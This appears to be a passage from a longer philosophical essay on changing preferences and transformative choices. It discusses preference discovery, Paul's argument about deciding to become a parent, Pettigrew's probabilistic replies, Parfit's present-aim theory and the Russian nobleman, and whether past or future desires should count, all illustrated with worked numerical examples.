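A person with fixed tastes may not know what they are. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2017) assume that people have stable preferences and learn them only by trying things. One of them had long assumed that she would dislike celeriac, until she ate some.

In their model, a woman called Alice has a true utility function u(x | B), where B stands for the facts about her tastes. At time t she believes that the facts are B_t, so she picks the affordable option that maximises u(x | B_t). Her loss is the difference between the best she could have done by her true tastes and what she actually gets:

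loss at t = max u(x | B) − u(x_t | B)

where x_t is her choice. She corrects her belief about a food only after eating it often enough to learn her taste for it.

Alice thinks that apples are better than oranges and that bananas are disgusting. In fact she would love bananas, quite likes oranges and can't stand apples. To put illustrative numbers on this, and to let her buy one fruit at a time:

| | Apple | Orange | Banana |
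|---|---|---|---|
| What Alice expects | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| What she would experience | −4 | 3 | 8 |

One bite corrects her mistake about apples, but she never has a reason to try a banana, so that mistake lasts for life. Whenever oranges and bananas are both on offer, she takes the orange and loses 8 − 3 = 5. After the apple, her choices are perfectly consistent, so an economist studying them could easily conclude that she knows what she likes.

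This asymmetry makes people too pessimistic, on average, about things they haven't tried, because experience corrects overestimates while underestimates persist. The model also implies that more experienced people are more likely to be pleasantly surprised by an experience forced on them. If Alice knows that she may be wrong, she will try some unpromising foods as an experiment, but not those she is nearly sure she'd hate. She has less reason to experiment as she gets older. Learning from similar foods may help or mislead her, since a nice plantain could persuade her to try a banana, but a nasty one could put her off bananas for good. Delaney and colleagues expect people to find it especially hard to learn their tastes in things they choose only a few times, such as houses and spouses.

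Aneri, as Pettigrew describes her, isn't mistaken about her present values. Her decision would be much easier if it were a case of preference discovery, in which police work would reveal that she had liked conformity all along. The 7 would then correct the 3, and she should go by the 7 for the same reason that Alice should eat bananas.

### Models in which preferences change

Some changes seem to need a different kind of explanation. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, describe a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes the rest of his life to charity. He presumably knew beforehand that charities help people and that he would die one day. On their account, what changes is which features of his options move him. They call these features "motivationally salient", and give the utility of an option x as

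u_S(x) = sum of v_j(x_j) over every feature j in S

S is the set of features that currently motivate the person, x_j describes the option with respect to feature j, and v_j is the value the person places on x_j. A change in S can change the person's preferences even if all their beliefs stay the same.

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, illustrate a more general version with cakes. Suppose someone ranks combinations of features from best to worst: sweet and healthy, healthy only, sweet only, neither. If only sweetness motivates them, they see a sweet, unhealthy cake as "sweet only" and a plain, healthy one as "neither", so they prefer the sweet one. Once health also motivates them, they see the plain cake as "healthy only" and prefer it. This change can happen even if they knew all along which cake was healthy.

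Dietrich and List give several reasons why new information can't explain every such change. People normally retain facts they have learned, but they often switch back and forth between preferences as their circumstances change. People also guard against their own later preferences. A man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he expects that he would give in to the appeal of wine once inside. If his preferences could change only through information, he would have no need to restrict his own choices.

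Their account still keeps the ranking of combinations of features fixed. The additive version is therefore an awkward fit for Aneri, because conformity already matters to her and would come to matter more, but the values v_j do not change. The model would need another feature of police work, such as camaraderie, that begins to motivate her after she joins.

Strohmaier and Messerli go further and argue that fundamental preferences can change. One task for a theory of such changes is to describe how a change in one preference affects the others. If a music fan prefers Bowie to Britney and Britney to the Bee Gees, and then comes to prefer the Bee Gees to Bowie, she must change at least one other preference or her preferences will be circular. They discuss a model by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which she makes the smallest change that restores consistency.

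They also discuss a rule from the philosopher Richard Bradley that does this with numbers. If α₁, α₂ and so on are the mutually exclusive ways things could be, the new desirability of an option β is

W(β) = sum over i of [V(β | α_i) + W(α_i)] × Q(α_i | β)

V is the person's old desirability function, W is the new one, and Q gives their new probabilities. In Aneri's case, α₁ could be a strict workplace and α₂ a looser one. Suppose the police force is certainly strict and the conservation office certainly looser, so each sum has only one term. Suppose also that she currently values strictness at −2 and looseness at 2, and that, given these settings, the jobs' other attractions are worth 5 for the police and 4 for conservation. Police work then comes to 5 − 2 = 3 and conservation to 4 + 2 = 6, which are her present figures. If training reverses her attitudes to strictness and looseness, the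 totals become 5 + 2 = 7 and 4 − 2 = 2, the figures she would have as an officer. The rule gives the consequences of her new attitudes but does not explain why she acquired them.

### Can choices tell the models apart?

Choices can be evidence against particular models. In the basic version of preference discovery, Alice never changes her mind about two fruits once she has learned her taste for both, so a later reversal would refute that version. Dietrich and List's account becomes testable with an added assumption, such as that at most three yes-or-no features of the options can motivate a person at once. Three such features allow only 2³ = 8 combinations, so someone who ranked nine cakes without ties in one sitting would refute the assumption.

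The general claim that underlying preferences never change is much harder to refute, because its defenders can adjust their explanation to fit the case. If Alice does reverse her ranking, they can say she may have forgotten what bananas taste like, and Delaney and colleagues include such forgetting in an extended version of their model. Dietrich and List show that even their own account has an equivalent with stable preferences, in which people have a fixed ranking of options as they perceive them and only the perception changes. More generally, a modeller can restore a fixed utility function by including the person's state of mind in the description of each outcome. The versions with fixed and changing preferences then predict the same choices, and Dietrich and List suggest that we may need psychology to decide between them.

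A good fit does not favour models with changing preferences either. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) compares a model in which only information changes, one in which prior beliefs can also change, and one in which fundamental desires can change as well. The third can explain anything the other two can because it allows more to vary. Strohmaier and Messerli therefore compare such models on simplicity and on how well they match what we know about the mind, and they expect fixed preferences to be the better explanation in some cases, possibly including fashion.

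Whether preferences have changed matters for advice as well as for explanation. Suppose Aneri joins the police and, five years later, turns down a transfer to conservation. She may have become skilled at getting satisfaction from police work, discovered that it suited her all along, or come to value conformity more. Any of these could explain her refusal. In the first two cases, she had good reason to join when she was deciding, because the job would give her more of what she already wanted. In the third, she would have been joining to satisfy values she did not yet have.

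## Can one rationally choose an experience whose effect on one's values is unforeseeable?

Aneri has a good idea of how police work would change her. People deciding whether to have a first child, emigrate or join a religious order often know much less. They may not know what their new life would be like or what they would come to care about. Some philosophers doubt that anyone in this position can choose rationally.

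### Big decisions

Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, suggests that decision theory works for ordinary decisions but may not work for very small or very big ones, just as Newtonian physics works well for middle-sized objects but fails at the subatomic scale and in outer space. Oxford University Press (2021) illustrates very small decisions with a shopper facing identical boxes of corn flakes. Weighing up the boxes would be silly, so the shopper just picks one.

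Ullmann-Margalit calls a decision big if it changes a person's core beliefs and desires and can't be undone. She had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had feared, and was happy. He had not wanted to have a boring father's preferences, but he approved of them once he had them. As in Aneri's case, whether he chose well depends on which preferences we use, and Ullmann-Margalit asks who is supposed to make that judgment.

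She recommends that people in such cases try to act reasonably, without expecting to find the best option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means making the change more gradual and easier to reverse, as a couple do when they live together before marrying. The advice suits marriage better than parenthood, because nobody can have a child for a trial period. Gradual change is also risky, because if each step slightly alters what a person wants, they may approve of every step and still end up with a life they would have refused at the start.

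The man in this story correctly predicted how he would change, but L. A. Paul's 2014 book, *Transformative Experience*, is mainly about what people can't predict.

### Paul's argument

Paul opens with the choice of whether to become a vampire. Becoming one would be epistemically transformative, because no one could know what it is like without experiencing it, and personally transformative, because it would presumably change a person's core preferences, for example by giving them an interest in blood.

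Either of these two kinds of transformation can occur without the other. Durian is a fruit that many people love and many others hate, and nobody knows how it tastes until they try it. Paul compares such cases to the philosopher Frank Jackson's story about Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room reading about the physics of colour. When Mary first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like, which her books could not teach her. A first taste of durian similarly teaches a person what it tastes like, but it does not change their core preferences. Fernando, by contrast, expects to care more about his children's inheritance when he retires. His preferences will change, but he already understands well enough what it is to care about one's children.

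Paul's main example is having a first child, which she believes transforms people in both ways. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that the natural way of making this choice, by reflecting on what having a child would be like, cannot be rational. The argument has four premises:

1. To choose rationally, a person takes the option with the highest expected utility, so they need a value for each possible outcome.
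2. In a personal choice like this one, a central part of an outcome's value is what it would be like for that person to live it. Paul calls this part subjective value. It includes pleasure and pain, but also the felt character of a whole life, with its emotions, beliefs and desires.
3. A person can assess an outcome's subjective value only by imagining what it would be like, and can do that only if they have had an experience of the same kind.
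4. Someone who has never had a child has had no experience of the same kind.

If all four are true, a childless person can't put a value on parenthood, and so can't rank it against staying childless. Unlike the university applicant in the earlier example, who knew that acceptance was worth 20 but not whether the university would say yes, the childless person doesn't know the utility of the outcome itself. The argument applies equally to people who decide against children because they imagine a life of exhaustion.

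In a passage quoted in Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul accepts that the decision to have a child can sometimes be rational. She claims only that people can't make it rationally by imagining what having their child would be like and basing their preferences on that. A king who has a child because he needs an heir can choose rationally, since his reason doesn't depend on what fatherhood feels like.

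The first premise is that utilities are real attitudes, which many decision theorists reject, as Pettigrew points out in *Transformative experience and decision theory*. If utilities only summarise preferences, someone who prefers to have a child is rational as long as their preferences are consistent, even if they don't know what parenthood is like. This avoids Paul's problem, but it doesn't help people who haven't yet formed a preference and want to use decision theory to form one.

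Even if the argument fails, a second problem remains. Suppose a drug could show someone accurately what a parent's life is like, including the parent's delight in the child. If they now found the prospect dreary, they would still have to decide whether their present view or the parent's delight should count. Most replies to Paul concern only the first problem.

### Choosing for the sake of discovery

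Paul's own solution is to ask whether we want to discover what an experience is like, rather than whether we would enjoy it. Someone who has never tasted durian can know that they want to find out how it tastes without knowing whether they would like it. Paul thinks we should approach parenthood in the same way, by asking whether we want to discover what life as a parent is like and who we would become, however it turns out. A person can then rationally have a child because they want that discovery, or decline because they don't.

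Paul also wants the choice to be authentic, which for her means that people reflect on their own preferences from their own point of view and then live with the result. She thinks someone who has a child because most parents in a survey report being happy has given up this point of view and let "Big Data or Big Morality" settle their future. Many people seem to share some of this concern. In an experiment by Oktar and Lombrozo, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, participants imagined choosing between a partner who was better on paper and one who felt right. They strongly favored the one who felt right and saw the choice as involving authenticity.

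The discovery account has found few supporters. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, accepts it for trying a new fruit when it is safe and nothing else is at stake. But he thinks it would usually sound frivolous and self-absorbed to go to war or have a child just to see what it felt like. *Choosing to be changed* similarly objects that the account ignores moral reasons and the commitments that make up a person's practical identity. Paul could reply that these are moral objections, which would apply to any self-interested choice. That seems fair, but the account still doesn't help someone choosing between parenthood and a monastery, who would discover something new either way.

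Pettigrew has a more basic objection. The only way to discover how durian tastes is to eat it, so choosing the discovery and choosing the fruit have the same outcome. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a woman values the discovery of parenthood at 3 and staying childless at 2. Everything else about being a parent would be worth either 7 or −8 to her, so parenthood as a whole is worth either 10 or −5. The discovery alone is worth more than staying childless, but it gives her a sufficient reason to have a child only if she ignores the value of everything else about being a parent. Paul can hardly tell her to ignore that value, because Paul's original argument depended on its being too important to leave out.

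### Can people know enough in advance?

The Stanford Encyclopedia reports several philosophers' arguments against the claim that a childless person cannot imagine parenthood. Elizabeth Harman points to people who have helped bring up a much younger sibling or watched a close friend become a parent. Meena Krishnamurthy argues that we can learn what having a child is like from similar experiences, such as babysitting or raising a cat. Amy Kind treats imagination as a skill that comes in degrees, so someone who is good at it can start from an evening's babysitting and work up to imagining parenthood. Sharadin (2015) thinks reasonable expectations about what parenthood is like are enough for a rational decision. For example, many people have been short of sleep and money, and know that new parents often are.

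Paul replies that if Harman's experiences taught her what being a parent is like, then having a child would not be epistemically transformative for her, though it could be for someone else. This reply protects the definition but makes the fourth premise much weaker, because whether the argument applies to someone now depends on what that person has lived through. It may not apply to an eldest daughter who raised three brothers.

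People may also be able to choose rationally without full knowledge. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that a new experience usually resembles some familiar ones, and that the partial knowledge this gives us is often enough to judge how desirable we would find it. Villiger's 2024 survey of the debate cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people forecast their feelings about transformative outcomes about as accurately as their feelings about familiar ones. This makes it harder to argue that transformative choices are a special case, although it doesn't show that people forecast either kind of outcome well.

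These replies are weakest for experiences that resemble nothing a person has had before. Someone deaf from birth, for example, can't start with a milder version of hearing and build up to it.

Dougherty and colleagues have a second reply that works even then. They imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a positive experience that nobody can describe. A person who knows this can rationally choose to look, even with no idea what they will experience. If the example is sound, the third premise is false, because a person can know that an outcome is good without being able to imagine it. Bykvist similarly argues that to know that being a vampire would have subjective value for you, you need to know only that you would like how it felt.

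Paul accepts that a person could choose to look in the box, but says they would not be choosing on the basis of what the experience is like. In her 2019 reply to critics, she writes that telling a woman she will be happier as a mother doesn't tell her what being a mother will be like. This is true, and someone may care about that knowledge for its own sake. But the argument was supposed to show that the woman can't rank her options without it, and she may well be able to rank them if she knows she will be happier.

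According to Villiger's survey, Paul allows exceptions. She accepts that a person can rationally and authentically refuse heroin without being able to imagine taking it, because there is very reliable scientific evidence that it turns out badly. Evidence about other people can therefore support an authentic choice if it is reliable enough. The evidence about parenthood is less uniform, since parents' reports vary and the surveys described earlier found a minority who would not have children again. But it is hard to see why a choice based on evidence that applies to 99 per cent of people should be authentic if one based on evidence that applies to 80 per cent is not. Less uniform evidence leaves more room for error, which is a reason to use probabilities.

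### Can known values settle the choice?

Other critics accept that subjective value may be unknowable but deny that people always need to know it. People can also consider money, a partner's wishes and the effect on their career, which are all easier to assess. Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, argue that transformative choices are non-rational only under assumptions about decision-making that Paul takes from her own culture. They call people who judge an outcome very largely by how it feels to live through it "texture fetishists", and think few of us are like this.

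Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, turn this idea into a calculation. In their example, a woman considers three things when deciding whether to have a child. Each has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. She then scores each option from 0 to 1 on each consideration:

| | Weight | Having a child | Not having a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her partner's wishes | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
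| Money | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What it would be like | 0.25 | unknown | unknown |

Leaving out the unknown row, the totals are:

having a child: 1 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.575

not having a child: 0 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175

Even if what it would be like to have a child counted entirely against having one, the second total would rise only to 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425, still less than 0.575. She can therefore rank her options without the missing figures. In general, the known considerations settle the choice whenever the gap between the totals is at least as large as the weight of the unknown consideration. They can never settle it if that weight is more than one half.

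To find out how much weight people give to what parenthood would be like, Reuter and Messerli asked 53 childless people to rate the importance of six considerations in deciding whether to become a parent. Imagining the experience came fourth, at 7.68 out of 10, behind discussing it with a partner, the cost, and whether a child would fit with other goals in life, but the differences between these four weren't significant. It made up an average of 17 per cent of each person's total ratings.

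The survey did not ask whether each consideration counted for or against having a child, so Reuter and Messerli went through all 32 possible combinations for the other five. On average, the known considerations settled the choice in about 65 per cent of these combinations. They describe this as roughly a 65 per cent chance of making a rational choice, but that assumes all 32 combinations are equally likely, and nobody has measured how common each is. Two of the considerations, talking to a partner and reading about the pros and cons, were also ways of gathering information, and people who do either may well be trying to learn what parenthood is like.

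Paul's claim that subjective value can swamp everything else raises a harder problem. The calculation works because the unknown consideration can never contribute more than 0.25. If parenthood might be far better or far worse than anything the woman has known, she has no reason to accept that limit. A survey can't supply the limit either, because the people asked how important the experience is haven't yet had it.

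Villiger (2023), in *Rational transformative decision-making*, agrees with Paul that swamping is possible and tries to control it with a method for people who want the transformative outcome. Suppose a woman wants a child. Earlier transformative changes that she wanted, such as moving abroad, felt good once they happened, and other people's testimony suggests that the same is true for those who wanted a child. She can then infer that the subjective value of parenthood is probably positive, though not how large it is. If parenthood's other values total 3 and her life without children is worth 2 overall, having a child is worth more than 3 and is the better choice. If those other values total only 1, the method doesn't settle which choice is better.

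This is a clever way to choose with very little information, but few people have made enough life-changing decisions to know how reliable their desires are. The testimony also has to support the claim that the experience is good on average, and an experience can be good for most people without being good on average if it is bad enough for the rest.

### Putting the uncertainty into the calculation

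Pettigrew's reply assumes less about what people care about. He accepts that a childless person doesn't know how much they would value being a parent. But decision theory already assigns probabilities to other things people don't know, and he does the same for this. He calls this fine-graining, because it divides one state of the world, "I become a parent", into several, each of which specifies how much the person would value it.

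Take the woman for whom parenthood would be worth either 10 or −5, and for whom staying childless is worth 2. If p is the probability that it would be worth 10, then

EU(child) = 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

If p is the probability of the good outcome, having a child has an expected utility of 15p − 5. Not having a child has a utility of 2, so having a child is the better choice if p is greater than 7/15, or about 0.47. Its expected utility is 4 if the chance of the good outcome is 60 per cent, and 1 if the chance is 40 per cent. She doesn't need to imagine either outcome to do this calculation.

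To estimate p, she can ask parents how much they value being parents. In an example about adoption, Pettigrew supposes that 10 per cent of parents value it at 10, 60 per cent at 3 and 30 per cent at −12. The average is 1 + 1.8 − 3.6 = −0.8, even though 70 per cent are glad to be parents. The share of happy parents is therefore not enough, because it leaves out how unhappy the others are.

Paul objects that a choice made this way is inauthentic, since it relies on other people's values. Pettigrew replies that using other people as evidence about oneself is different from deferring to them. He would stop relying on a survey of parents if he learned that their values were utterly different from his own in every other part of life, but he would have no reason to stop if he were simply following the majority. This reply seems right, because a person who chooses this way is still trying to get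 what they themselves would value, even though they may not fully understand what they are choosing.

Sarah Moss objects to the quality of the evidence. She holds that a probability gives a person a reason to act only if they know it. Suppose parenthood turns out to be worth 10 for 60 per cent of parents, and the woman is moderately anxious. The figure may differ for anxious parents, and differ again for those with little help from relatives. Moss argues that a person doesn't know their chance is 60 per cent if they can't rule out belonging to a relevant group with a different rate. More of these groups become relevant when the stakes are high, so choosing a sandwich spread is easier to justify than having a child.

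Pettigrew agrees that it would be unreasonable for the woman to simply adopt the overall figure, and suggests she include her doubts in the calculation. Suppose she thinks the rate for anxious parents is equally likely to be 60 per cent or 30 per cent. Her own probability should then be 45 per cent, which gives an expected utility of 15 × 0.45 − 5 = 1.75. That is just below 2, so she should stay childless, whereas using the overall figure she would have chosen to have a child.

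Moss could answer that this still isn't knowledge, because the woman may have missed some other trait that matters. But by that standard we would know very few probabilities. Pettigrew describes a doctor whose treatment cures 98 per cent of patients and makes the other 2 per cent much worse. The doctor can't rule out that a given patient belongs to some group with a different cure rate. If Moss's objection means that the woman can't use her estimate, then the doctor can't use the 98 per cent figure either, so the objection isn't specific to transformative experience.

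Suppose Moss is right, and the woman knows only that her chance of the good outcome is between 30 and 60 per cent. Having a child is then worth somewhere between −0.5 and 4, and staying childless is worth 2. On what Pettigrew calls a liberal rule, a choice is permissible if it is best for at least one probability in the range, so she may choose either. On a conservative rule, a choice must be best for every probability in the range, so both are forbidden, although she has to make one of them. The liberal rule is more plausible, and it largely supports Paul's suspicion that, for many people, reason may not settle whether to have a child.

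So far, the calculation has also assumed that parenthood would be worth either 10 or −5. In his earlier article, Pettigrew says that people do know which utilities are possible, because they are all real numbers. But a list of every number is of little use without a probability for each, and small probabilities of extreme values can decide the matter. Suppose the woman gives parenthood a 59 per cent chance of being worth 10, a 40 per cent chance of being worth −5 and a 1 per cent chance of being worth −300:

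EU(child) = 0.59 × 10 + 0.40 × (−5) + 0.01 × (−300) = 5.9 − 2 − 3 = 0.9

She should then stay childless. If she lowers the chance of disaster from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and adds the difference to the chance of the good outcome, the expected utility of having a child rises to 3.69 and she should have one. Imagining the outcomes is a poor way to judge which of the two probabilities is right.

Bykvist connects this problem to research on "awareness of unawareness", in which people know that an action may have consequences they can't yet conceive of. Decision theory normally assumes that a person can list the possible consequences, even if they don't know which will happen. This difficulty is manageable for parenthood, because a great many people have had children and many have described the worst of it. It is much more serious for experiences with few or no precedents, such as acquiring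 a sense that no human has had.

### Whose values do the numbers measure?

Paul is probably right that most people can't decide whether to have a first child by imagination alone. They need to rely on similar experiences and on what parents tell them, and they may have to act on rough probabilities. But people rely on such evidence in many other decisions, and fine-graining shows how they can do so rationally. The argument that nobody can rationally choose an unfamiliar experience applies only to experiences so new that there is almost no evidence about how good or bad they could be.

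The problem of changing preferences is harder to solve with probabilities. The figures of 10 and −5 could describe two different women. The first wants a close and busy family life and will go on wanting it, but she doesn't know whether parenthood would give it to her. Parenthood is worth 10 to her if it would and −5 if it wouldn't. The second would hate a parent's life by her present values, and she rates it at −5. There is an 80 per cent chance that having a child would change her values so that she rated it at 10. Otherwise, she would still rate it at −5.

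Suppose the first woman's chance of the good outcome is also 80 per cent. Both calculations then give parenthood a value of 15 × 0.8 − 5 = 7, compared with 2 for staying childless. For the first woman, this is a good reason to have a child. But by the second woman's present values, parenthood is worth −5 whether or not she changes, which is less than the 2 for a childless life. The calculation favours parenthood only because it uses the values she would have afterwards. Like the man who feared becoming boring, she may object to having those values at all, and better evidence about how likely she is to acquire them would not answer her objection.

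Pettigrew recognises this and proposes that each possibility should specify a person's local utilities at every time in their life, which the person should then combine into their decision-making utility. This lets the second woman include both her present −5 and the 10 she may come to give parenthood, along with her uncertainty about whether she will change. But he says that the method provides little more than a framework for asking the difficult questions precisely. The main one is how much weight each set of values should get. The woman should stay childless if she gives the later values no weight, and have the child if she gives them full weight.

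## Should present preferences decide, or do past and future ones count too?

Fernando would like a tenth of his pension to go to charity, but he knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. More information wouldn't help him decide whether his present preferences have authority over his later ones. Blandine, who has given up music for physics, could ask the same about the preferences she has lost.

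### The case for the present

The simplest view is that people should act on what they want at the time of choosing. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls this the present-aim theory. He contrasts it with the self-interest theory, on which a person has most reason to do whatever would be best for their life as a whole, and no part of that life counts for less because of when it happens.

Present-aim theorists disagree about which present desires count. On the version Parfit calls instrumental, all of them count, and stronger ones count for more. On the deliberative version, people should do what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. Parfit prefers a critical version, on which some desires are also excluded because they are irrational in themselves. He imagines a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to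 pain on any future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday, although he knows that Tuesday's pain will hurt just as much when it comes. If he would still be indifferent after thinking clearly, only the critical version allows us to call him irrational.

The theory doesn't recommend living for the moment, since someone who now wants a comfortable old age has a present reason to save for it. But on the instrumental version, the wishes they will have in old age give them no reason to act now unless they already care about those wishes.

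Parfit's best argument for the theory uses an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A young man values spontaneity, risk and strong emotions, and expects that in twenty years he will value security, wealth and status. If satisfying his desires over his whole life is best for him, then under the self-interest theory he should give both sets of values equal weight, discounting the later ones only for the chance that he never comes to hold them. He should therefore think twice before signing a radical petition that might embarrass him at forty-five. Parfit finds this irrational, because the young man would be giving later values he considers contemptible the same weight as present values he considers justified.

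The argument works only for preferences that rest on a judgment about what is worth wanting. Erik doesn't think people who dislike rollercoasters are making a mistake, so he has no reason to resist his ninety-year-old self's preferences. Fernando does think charity has the better claim to his money, so the argument applies to him. Aneri's case is less clear, because someone can value conformity as an ideal or simply feel comfortable with it.

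A more modest person might say that their later self could be right. Parfit replies that if the young man expects to become wiser, and knows what he will then believe, he has in effect changed his mind already. Parfit adds that if the young man merely thinks he has no special claim to be right, the same modesty should make him defer to other sensible people as well as to himself at forty-five.

Parfit also argues from a parallel between persons and times. According to the self-interest theory, a person may ignore a stranger's wishes because they belong to someone else. A present-aim theorist can ask why that person may not also ignore wishes of their own that they don't have now. One natural reply is that we will be there when our future wishes go unsatisfied, whereas we will never be the stranger. In *Rationality and Time* (1984), Parfit answers that this only points out that persons and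 times differ, and doesn't show why it should matter whose wish it is but not when they have it. This is a good challenge to the self-interest theory, but it doesn't establish the present-aim theory. Someone who accepts the parallel could equally conclude that everyone's wishes count, including those of their own future selves.

### Planning for a self who will disagree

People who foresee a change in what they want can do something about it. The economist Robert Strotz gave the standard account of their options in a 1955 article, *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. The article is about people who care less about rewards the further off they are, and who change their plans as the rewards get closer.

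Suppose a woman can have a reward worth 6 in May or one worth 10 in June, and that she divides the value of each by one plus the number of months she has to wait:

In March: 6 / (1 + 2) = 2 for May, and 10 / (1 + 3) = 2.5 for June

In May: 6 / (1 + 0) = 6 for May, and 10 / (1 + 1) = 5 for June

In March she plans to wait for the larger reward, but when May comes she takes the smaller one. This wouldn't happen if each month's delay reduced a reward's value by the same proportion. If each month halved the value, for example, she would prefer the smaller reward all along, by 1.5 to 1.25 in March and by 6 to 5 in May. Strotz showed that, when the discount depends only on the length of the delay, people can be relied on to keep to their plans only if the rate is constant.

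Suppose the June reward is a holiday that requires a non-refundable deposit in March. In May, she will be tempted to spend the rest of the money on clothes. A planner who doesn't foresee this pays the deposit and then loses it. One who foresees it but can't prevent it doesn't pay the deposit, because she chooses the best plan among those she will carry out. One who can bind herself pays the deposit and has her bank lock the rest of the money away until June.

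Fernando has similar options. He could assume that he will always be charitable, give more to charity now while he still wants to, or bind himself by signing the pension form. But his case is harder than the holidaymaker's, because her change of preference is brief and she will probably be glad in June that she couldn't get at the money. Fernando's new preference may last for the rest of his life, and he may never be glad that he signed.

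The present-aim theory supports binding in both cases. It would also support the older Fernando if he found a way to cancel the arrangement, since by then his present aim would be to help his children. Under this theory, each of them should act on his own present aim. The younger man gets his way because he acts first, and the theory doesn't settle which of them is right.

Parfit's Russian nobleman raises the same problem with more at stake. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, quotes the case in full. A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals,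 she should think that he no longer exists and that her husband is a corrupted later self. In middle age he does ask, and she refuses.

Parfit thinks the wife understands the situation correctly. On his view, a person's identity over time consists of psychological links, such as memories and intentions, which can be strong or weak. When they become weak enough, we can speak of a new self. The wife made her promise to the young man, and only he could release her from it.

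Beck objects that Parfit applies this idea to only one side of the bargain. If the middle-aged man is too separate from the young man to release the wife from her promise to him, then the young man has given away land that someone else was going to inherit. If they aren't that separate, the middle-aged man can release her. Beck adds that twenty years would have changed the wife too, so by Parfit's reasoning her promise and her marriage vows might no longer bind her. The husband has also presumably kept many of his memories and character traits, which should give him some say.

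It can seem unfair for a person's earlier self to rule the later ones, even if we don't accept Parfit's view of identity. Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, points out that the earlier self has this power only because time runs in one direction. She argues that each self is equally entitled to live by its own principles. The present self may therefore pursue its own plans, but must not destroy the health, education, income or other means a later self would need to pursue different ones. For example, a teenager who wants to be a professional athlete can train hard, as long as she also gets enough schooling to do something else.

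The young Russian could reply that leaving the decision to his later self would be no better. He knows that the older man would keep the land, so doing nothing would let values he rejects decide what happens to the peasants. Viganò's principle is compatible with much of this reply, because it limits what a person may take from his later self without requiring him to adopt that self's values. Fernando would keep nine tenths of his pension, so the principle probably allows him to sign. It also allows the Russian to give away his estates if he keeps enough to live on and start again.

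The young Russian is easy to side with because his cause is attractive. We can test whether we accept his reasoning by imagining a young landowner who expects to become a socialist and ties up his estate so that he can never give it away. The present-aim theory supports this choice just as strongly. Anyone who objects to it is probably judging the two men by the merits of their causes rather than by when they held them.

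### Wishes a person no longer has

If future desires can be ignored because they aren't present, so can past ones. Most people find it much easier to accept ignoring past desires than future ones, and this is a problem for theories that count everything a person wants over a lifetime.

The philosopher Richard Brandt raised the problem in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), as an objection to defining a person's welfare as the satisfaction of their desires. Desires change over time, and he saw no plausible way to decide which ones to satisfy when they do. He imagines a six-year-old who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a rollercoaster. If he has lost interest by fifty, hardly anyone would tell him to ride it because he wanted to at six. But Brandt also describes a man who was a sceptic for most of his life and never wanted a priest at his deathbed, but weakens at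 the end and asks for one. It isn't obvious that this man's latest desire should take priority.

R. M. Hare proposed a rule in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that excludes past desires. A prudent person satisfies the desires they have now about the present, and the desires they will have at each later time about that time. The boy's wish concerned a time 44 years later, so it doesn't count. The rule gives a sensible answer about the birthday, but it also excludes the sceptic's lifelong wish about his death. Fernando's present wish about his pension is excluded because it too is about a later time, so his children would get the money.

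Parfit and Bricker both use a distinction that removes some of these conflicts without such a sweeping rule. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence, meaning the person wants the thing only if they still want it when the time comes. In Bricker's example, someone ordering a large dinner wants dessert afterwards but will be too full to want it by then. If their desire is conditional, they don't now prefer eating an unwanted dessert to skipping it, so their earlier and later preferences don't conflict.

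Other desires are unconditional. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train, hearing about her ambitions and strongly wanting her to succeed. He knows they will never meet again, but his desire for her success isn't conditional on his continuing to care about it. Bricker describes a man who devotes his life to writing a masterpiece that will make him famous after his death. The man finishes it, falls fatally ill, and calmly decides at the last moment that he doesn't care about posthumous fame. Bricker thinks that if someone had asked the man in his youth whether to leave the decision about publishing to this altered later self, he would have said "definitely not!"

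The distinction settles many everyday cases, because people usually want enjoyable things only if they will still enjoy them. It probably explains the rollercoaster case, since the boy presumably wanted his birthday to be fun. But when a desire is unconditional, the distinction only confirms that the conflict is real, and doesn't settle whether the dying writer should post the manuscript.

Parfit's own past is a harder case for those who would count such desires. When he was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, and this desire did not depend on his continuing to have it. He later lost the desire, although he never came to think that poetry was less worthwhile. If all of a person's unconditional desires count equally, whenever they have them, he has a strong reason to write poems even though he no longer has any wish to, which most people would find hard to believe.

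A defender of the self-interest theory might say that we can ignore desires we lost because we changed our minds about what is worthwhile. That would cover Blandine, who no longer values the emotional side of life, but not Parfit, who lost his desire to write poems without such a change of mind. The defender must either tell him to write poems or admit that it matters when a person has a desire. If they admit this, they need a new explanation of why future desires should count as much as present ones.

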